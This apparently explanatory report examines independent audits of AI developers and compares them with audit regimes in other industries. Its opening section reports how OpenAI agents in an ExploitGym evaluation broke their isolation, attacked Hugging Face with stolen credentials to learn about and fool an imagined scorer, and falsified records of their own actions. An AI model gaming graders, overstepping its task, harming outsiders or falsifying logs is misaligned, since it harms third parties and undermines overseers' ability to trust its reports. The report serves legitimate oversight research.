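In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on the six days that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent investigating at OpenAI's offices.

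OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions about matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. They limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded message boards that agents had used during training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded three questions that METR had argued in an earlier proposal investigators should ask: how such behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances.

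The investigators received the agents' messages and transcripts with raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to research, so they couldn't test what triggered the behaviour by giving the same model a different task.

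OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also knew that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

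The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested whether this set was complete by comparing it with a copy of the agents' main message board. It drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to its author. Of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, it traced only three. OpenAI later traced six, and its own larger check indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

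OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied a fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR repeated the test and found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages, which implies, at the usual confidence level, that the set covered the agents that wrote at least about 95% of messages. Some transcripts were still incomplete, so METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the activity.

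METR learned only on its third visit, when it saw the additional transcripts, that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The false entries it found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A chain of hashes would not protect against this. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the audited model could have altered the logs, even if the developer is honest.

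### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 67 years to read all 1,300. METR therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, classify behaviour and write up the results. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR often had to defer to them.

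They made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR didn't notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second agent review the case, and that agent suggested the write-up might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

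About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

These problems affect some findings more than others. If the model finds a passage in which an agent plans to cheat, a person can confirm it by reading the passage. It is harder to check a report that the model found almost nothing. METR's searches found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people rather than automated checks. Because the model was inclined to excuse what it read, this is limited evidence that such deception was rare.

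An auditor could estimate how much a reader misses by having a model from another developer search the same transcripts. If the first model correctly flags $n_A$ transcripts, the second correctly flags $n_B$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the total number of cases is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}$$

Suppose the first model finds 96 falsified transcripts, the second finds 80, and 64 are on both lists. The estimated total is 120. The two lists together contain 112 different transcripts, so both models probably missed about eight. The formula assumes the models make independent mistakes. If both overlook the same subtle cases, the real total is higher, and planted cases would help reveal this.

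### Why the agents wanted to understand the scoring

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the test programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw, so many agents had no honest way to pass. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they had also read the paper, and they believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. According to METR, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

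The agents tried to understand and fool the scorer they imagined, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. METR had its analysis agents examine 100 transcripts of agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. In 97 of them, the agent expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing test solutions, which is a natural conclusion from the agents' actions, but their reasoning suggested a different main motive.

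This matters for reward-trained models because the agents attacked a company unrelated to their tasks, acting on a mistaken belief about how they would be graded. They often recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their assignment. An impossible task with a poorly understood scorer can therefore lead agents to attack outsiders as well as distort a test result. If developers put such tasks in training environments, they may also reward the model for investigating its graders.

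METR's evidence includes several clues that an auditor could follow up, but it doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents readily falsified records of their actions but showed little sign of manipulating their chain of thought. METR suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught them to disregard whether scorers could read it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. METR could not test this idea. OpenAI also redacted some context about how the main model was trained and used.

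An auditor with access to the training episodes could collect the attempts in which agents had used message boards since May and compare each attempt's reward with its group's average. If those attempts usually scored above average, training was making the behaviour more likely. Otherwise, the auditor would have to look for another cause.

A simple desire for a high score also can't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could only help others. Many of these agents believed they could no longer pass and so had little to lose, but at least one gave up a very large remaining budget. Sharing a reward among a team or training on examples of cooperation might teach a model to act this way, but the transcripts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

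### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The companies' terms have sometimes become more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, which it could not do with the Frontier Risk Report in May. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

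Another METR team had far more access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reproduces part of the team's report in German. Anthropic provided measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, computing power figures, test results for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

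METR was able to rely less on opinion than in its May review. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. An estimate based on test scores put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document had put it at 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to having included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

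Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say how much they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the key evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

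Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, especially if faster progress is itself dangerous. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put the evidence together, and much of it was open to several interpretations. The redactions prevent other experts, who might have reached different conclusions, from interpreting it themselves.

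METR was able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's own agents broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would have broad access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three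 incidents, then found a fourth after realising that it had missed a set of sessions. METR would therefore need to check whether the company's list of sessions is complete. METR's *Updates* page listed no report from this investigation in late November, nor did its front page on 5 December.

### How close the reviewers came to the rewards

METR's published accounts of these engagements do not describe any examination of the rewards, graders or environments a company used in training. The Hugging Face investigation came closest in method. METR read complete attempts and learned how OpenAI had scored them, but the attempts came from an evaluation rather than training. The acceleration team saw data about reinforcement learning, but used it to study the pace of progress. Redwood Research's review of accidental grading at OpenAI addressed rewards directly, but Redwood worked from a draft and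 conversations with staff.

The reviews of Anthropic's reports relied most heavily on company statements. METR supplemented such statements with its own tests for the May review and the Frontier Risk Report. In the Hugging Face case, METR had extensive logs but still relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

| Engagement | Most relevant material seen | Still needed to audit rewards | Main basis for the conclusions |
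|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage reviews, October 2025 and March 2026 | Unredacted reports; in 2025, answers about training on the chain of thought | Reward code, grader inputs, training episodes, checkpoints | Company reports and answers |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Some internal test and survey results | All training records | Company report, METR's tests and public experience with the model |
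| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning | Rewards, graders, environments and training episodes | METR's tests and company information |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 evaluation transcripts and facts about the scoring | Training episodes and rewards; a working copy of the main model and its checkpoints | Logs, mostly read by a model, and interviews |
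| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | All underlying training records | Company report alone |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Measurements from reinforcement learning | Individual rewards, graders, environments and episodes | Internal data and interviews |
| Anthropic incident investigation | Transcripts and staff, under the announced terms | Training records, if the terms don't cover them | No published findings by 5 December 2026 |

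## What do audits in other industries show?

Most auditors depend on the companies they check. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that in markets ranging from company accounts to food safety, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. Even unpaid reviewers of AI models, such as METR, depend on companies inviting them back. Older industries have had the same problem for decades, and some have found partial remedies.

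### How accountants decide how much to check

No accountant checks every transaction of a large company. The auditor first works out where the accounts are most likely to contain an error big enough to matter to an investor. The next step is to test the company's internal controls, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods can't also approve the payment. Textbooks express the trade-off between relying on controls and testing transactions directly as a product:

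$$\text{AR} = \text{IR}\times\text{CR}\times\text{DR}$$

Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Audit risk (AR) is the chance that a serious error arises and both the controls and the tests miss it.

The same reasoning works for the claim that reward hacking accounts for less than 1% of passing episodes. Suppose the auditor will accept at most a 5% risk of missing a hacking rate of 1%, and sets inherent risk at its maximum (IR = 1).

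| Assumed chance that the developer's controls miss the problem | Risk the auditor's own tests may leave | Random episodes to read |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 20% | 25% | 138 |

Good controls cut the number of episodes an auditor has to read by more than half. But if the auditor assumes the controls have a 20% chance of missing a problem and they in fact catch nothing, reading 138 episodes leaves a 25% risk of missing the problem instead of 5%.

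### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 with a clean audit record. It had moved debts and losses into separate entities, which accounting rules allowed it to leave off its books if outsiders put up at least 3% of the capital. Enron designed entities to meet that threshold, but at least one fell short.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had the access it needed. It also earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off the account. Andersen's staff later destroyed Enron documents as an official investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court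 overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had nearly ceased to exist.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the other services auditors can sell to their audit clients and requires them to keep working papers for seven years. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now hire them.

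The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) illustrates what inspecting an auditor involves. Inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits. They chose 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging topics picked the other four. In three of the audits, Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In one of these, its sample for testing part of a company's revenue was too small.

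All three came from the group chosen for risk. Only the 12 audits picked at random could represent Deloitte's audits as a whole. None of those 12 had a serious deficiency, but with so small a sample, the rate across all of Deloitte's audits could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors see the auditor's file and the company's public statements, but have no direct access to the company's books. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. Similarly, an inspector of AI auditors could establish from the auditor's file that the auditor had read too few episodes, but not whether the model had hacked its rewards.

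The latest deficiency rates have fallen sharply, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Auditors | Serious deficiencies, 2024 | Serious deficiencies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The four largest US firms (the Big Four) | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
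| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

Outsiders can't tell how much of the Big Four's improvement in PCAOB inspections is real. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook (2026) in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may also have removed some draft findings, which audit firms can challenge in private. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement about once in 14,000 times, according to the post, and earlier trends pointed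 to a rate of 14% to 17%.

The post says its explanation is speculative. A general loosening of standards would also not easily explain the slightly worse results for non-US firms in the global networks. But leniency towards the largest American firms could explain the figures as well as real improvement does. The PCAOB warns against comparing years, because it inspects a different mix of audits each time. It also took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). By contrast, in a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions, the number of inspected company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

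Even after two decades of inspections, the statistics depend on the inspector's independence as well as on the quality of the audits. The inspections have also made it possible to debate the problem using numbers, which nobody can yet do for audits of AI.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the large agencies began to charge the companies and banks that sell the debt. By the 2000s, banks were bundling thousands of home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. It could also use the agencies' own rating models to adjust a bundle until it just qualified for the top grade.

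The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received the highest rating from the agency Moody's in 2006 were eventually downgraded. That figure can't show that the way the agencies were paid was to blame, because they had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of business interests. One compared two teams within the same agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team dealing with new business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

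In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront. This gave issuers less reason to shop around and pay only for the rating they liked, but they still chose which agencies to hire.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides the most direct evidence on whether auditors report differently when someone other than the company they audit chooses and pays them. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors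 presumably never took them.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. They changed four things for a randomly chosen half of the plants.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.
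3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, with the same average as before.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

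| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditor's report | Repeat reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reforms reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

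The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an honest report. J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported higher pollution in the reformed one. Firms reported more truthfully when the plant could no longer choose or pay them and someone might repeat their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

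The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each treated plant received all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. With higher pay alone, plants could still bribe their auditors, and with repeat readings alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. They also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement.

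The accuracy score is itself a kind of reward, so it could have flaws of its own. For each pollutant $p$, it takes the difference between the two readings in standard deviations, $\Delta_p$. It then averages these over six water pollutants and three air pollutants:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{p\in\text{water}}\Delta_p+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\in\text{air}}\Delta_p\right)$$

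An auditor whose readings are all correct scores zero. But an auditor who reads too high for one pollutant and too low for another can also score zero, because the errors cancel. Anyone who pays AI auditors for accuracy would have to check the accuracy score for loopholes, just as the auditors check a developer's scoring.

Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

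### Breast implants and announced visits

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants certified by the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use.

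The certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone beforehand and presented records that showed the approved material. TÜV Rheinland mainly checked PIP's quality procedures and paperwork, and did not test the implants or examine the company's purchasing records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had the implants.

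In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. Certifiers had to act only if they had evidence of a problem, and PIP had taken care to hide that evidence. The EU has since required unannounced visits at least once every five years.

An AI auditor who reviews a developer's rules for approving graders, but not what the graders received, is in the same position as TÜV Rheinland. Even an honest company's procedures can be a poor guide to what it did. Anthropic had a clear policy against training on the chain of thought when its largest known exposure occurred.

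Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the chair of the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms, plans to concentrate less on individual audit files and more on the firms' own quality controls. This may help inspectors find the causes of bad audits sooner, but the PIP case is a reminder that they still need to open some files to learn whether the controls work.

### Delegated inspectors and resident inspectors

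The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an outsider would, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. In both, software that could push the plane's nose down acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had extended the software to work at lower speeds during development. It later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. Mention of the software was left out of the manuals. A congressional investigation also found conflicts of interest among the employees who acted for the FAA.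 Delegation gave the FAA expertise but left it dependent on Boeing to report a late change.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has based its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The inspectors can go where they like during an ordinary working day, and the commission's rules forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, because people who work together for years may become reluctant to criticise each other.

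However, inspectors can work on site and still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. An inspector based at an AI company could similarly miss a leaking grader because they didn't know to look at its input.

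### Yearly audits of large platforms

The closest existing parallel to an audit of rewards may be the EU's audits of large online platforms. These platforms' recommender systems choose what users see, often by predicting measurable reactions such as clicks or viewing time. Like a reward, these reactions are only a proxy for what users or society might want.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and must step down after ten years. After each audit, the platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must eventually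 publish the report, though it can remove confidential passages. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

Platforms have mostly hired large accounting and consulting firms. In the first round, EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The reports, published in late 2024, listed shortcomings as well as duties the platforms had met. Some auditors declined to give an opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating, so the reports lack conclusions where readers most wanted them. The overall opinions are hard to compare because failing a single duty makes the whole opinion negative.

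Critics mainly object to the audit criteria. An auditor can easily check whether a platform offers a feed that doesn't use personal profiles. But the act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks, such as harm to mental health or elections, and doesn't define how much those risks must be reduced. Under the Commission's detailed rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Critics object that auditors may end up judging a platform by its own standards. Accounting firms had also argued before the audits began that they could hardly give a high level of assurance without agreed criteria.

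An audit of rewards could have the same result. If the developer defines reward hacking, an auditor may correctly report that almost none occurred under that definition, even if most engineers would call many of the accepted solutions hacks.

### When governments do the work themselves

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked why governments carry out some audits themselves and leave others to private firms. They compared nine regimes. Eight were in the United States and covered aircraft certification, approval of radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the monitoring of financial products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the platform audits in the EU.

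For each regime, they rated conditions such as the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking claims and the sensitivity of the information. They used rough proxies, such as a specialist's salary for the rarity of the necessary skills and the number of Google News results for public interest. They then compared these ratings with how much public bodies did at each stage, from developing the audit to collecting and judging the evidence.

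Public bodies did more of the auditing where the stakes, uncertainty, checking costs and secrecy were high and where a few companies dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues rated nuclear cybersecurity high for both potential harm and sensitive information. In that field, public bodies and the operators' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. Public bodies have a smaller role in auditing radio devices, because the devices are numerous and varied and a faulty one does relatively little harm. Private firms test the devices, and public bodies check those firms.

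The study describes who does the work, but Stein and colleagues say that they did not measure effectiveness or establish causes. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of high stakes from that of having few companies to audit, or from historical accident. The categories also leave out a lot of detail. The study counts aviation among the regimes where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, although Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

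Stein and colleagues observe that in several industries, including aviation and health care, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. If that pattern holds, handing audits to private firms before anyone knows how to do them well would reverse the usual order. Stein and colleagues use their findings to propose a division of labour for AI, but evidence from other industries can't by itself establish who should audit language models.

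### How far the comparisons hold

The regimes differ most in how much control the audited company keeps.

| Regime | Who audits | Who pays | Access | Frequency | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts | Private firm chosen by the company's directors | The company | Books, staff and controls | Yearly | Fines or bans for auditors; legal action against the company |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Agency chosen by the issuer | The issuer | Mostly what the issuer supplied | At issue, then monitoring | Loss of reputation |
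| EU medical devices at the time of PIP | Certifier chosen by the manufacturer | The manufacturer | Mainly procedures and paperwork | Periodic, announced visits | Loss of the certificate |
| US aircraft | The FAA and authorised company employees | Taxpayers and the manufacturer | Designs and tests | Each design, then continuing oversight | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| US nuclear plants | Government inspectors on site | Mostly operators, through fees to the regulator | The whole plant | Continuous | Fines or shutdown |
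| Gujarat's experiment | Private firm assigned at random | A central pool | Site visits and samples | Three visits a year | Plant closure; loss of the auditor's certification |
| Large platforms in the EU | Private firm chosen by the platform | The platform | Relevant data and premises | Yearly | Fines for the platform |

The case for independence applies well to AI because it depends on the auditor's incentives, not on what the auditor examines. An AI auditor who hopes for another contract has the same reason to be lenient as one who measures pollution. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and the size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI because many auditors there were probably inventing data, which nobody has shown that AI reviewers do. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms,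 but few organisations can currently audit a leading AI developer.

Repeating some of the auditor's work may be even easier in AI, because a stored episode stays the same, while the pollution at a plant can change between visits. A second team could reread a random fifth of the episodes an auditor had classified and compare verdicts. Andersen's shredding shows why the auditor's own notes need protection too. A rule that auditors must keep their working papers for years would suit AI with little change.

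Settled criteria are harder to carry over from other industries to AI audits. Accounting has detailed standards that developed over decades, and Gujarat's inspectors could compare a pollution reading with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Rewards have no comparable limit. Until the field has shared definitions and worked examples, when a second auditor disagrees with the first, the cause may be the wording of the claim as much as the quality of the first audit.

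People have long adapted what they prepare to the checks it must pass, as Enron's 3% entities and the mortgage bundles built to earn top ratings show. A balance sheet doesn't change its behaviour when an auditor looks at it, but a reward-trained model can, without anyone at the company intending it or knowing. Surprise visits would have helped against PIP because staff would have had no time to hide the silicone, but they help much less against a model that can recognise a test from the text it is given.

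This difference matters more for tests of the finished model than for audits of its training. Grader code, reward logs and saved checkpoints are much more like a company's books. They don't change when an auditor reads them, although agents with access to their own logs may falsify them, as OpenAI's agents did. Financial audit methods therefore suit the training records best.

Financial auditors also have more time than AI auditors. They examine a year that has ended and report a few months later, while an AI developer can change a grader in the afternoon and train on it overnight. Permanent access for inspectors, as in the nuclear industry, suits that pace better than a yearly visit, provided automated checks support the inspector.

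## What do laws and agreements now require?

No law or agreement covered here expressly requires a developer to keep its reward code, grader versions and episode logs and show them to an independent auditor, though some come fairly close. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires the largest developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would give auditors wide access to a developer's records.

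The table shows what laws and agreements require as of 5 December 2026. In the American texts, "frontier model" means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Instrument | Status | Whom it covers | Must developers be audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | No |
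| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same group | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | For audits, frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Yes, yearly |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with deadlines from 2027 to 2029 | Auditors | No |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | Binding on state agencies | State agencies | No |
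| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for bigger spenders | Yes, if it passes |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies that signed | They promise to be |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that signed | They accept outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

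### Safety plans in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (*SB 53*) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, they must send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

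The findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers". But the developers write the reports themselves. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure on the chain of thought seems to have been an honest mistake of this kind.

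New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template. The main addition in Illinois is the yearly audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the other two states.

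### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires a covered developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

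Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. But the audits still confirm that companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The EU's platform audits drew the same criticism.

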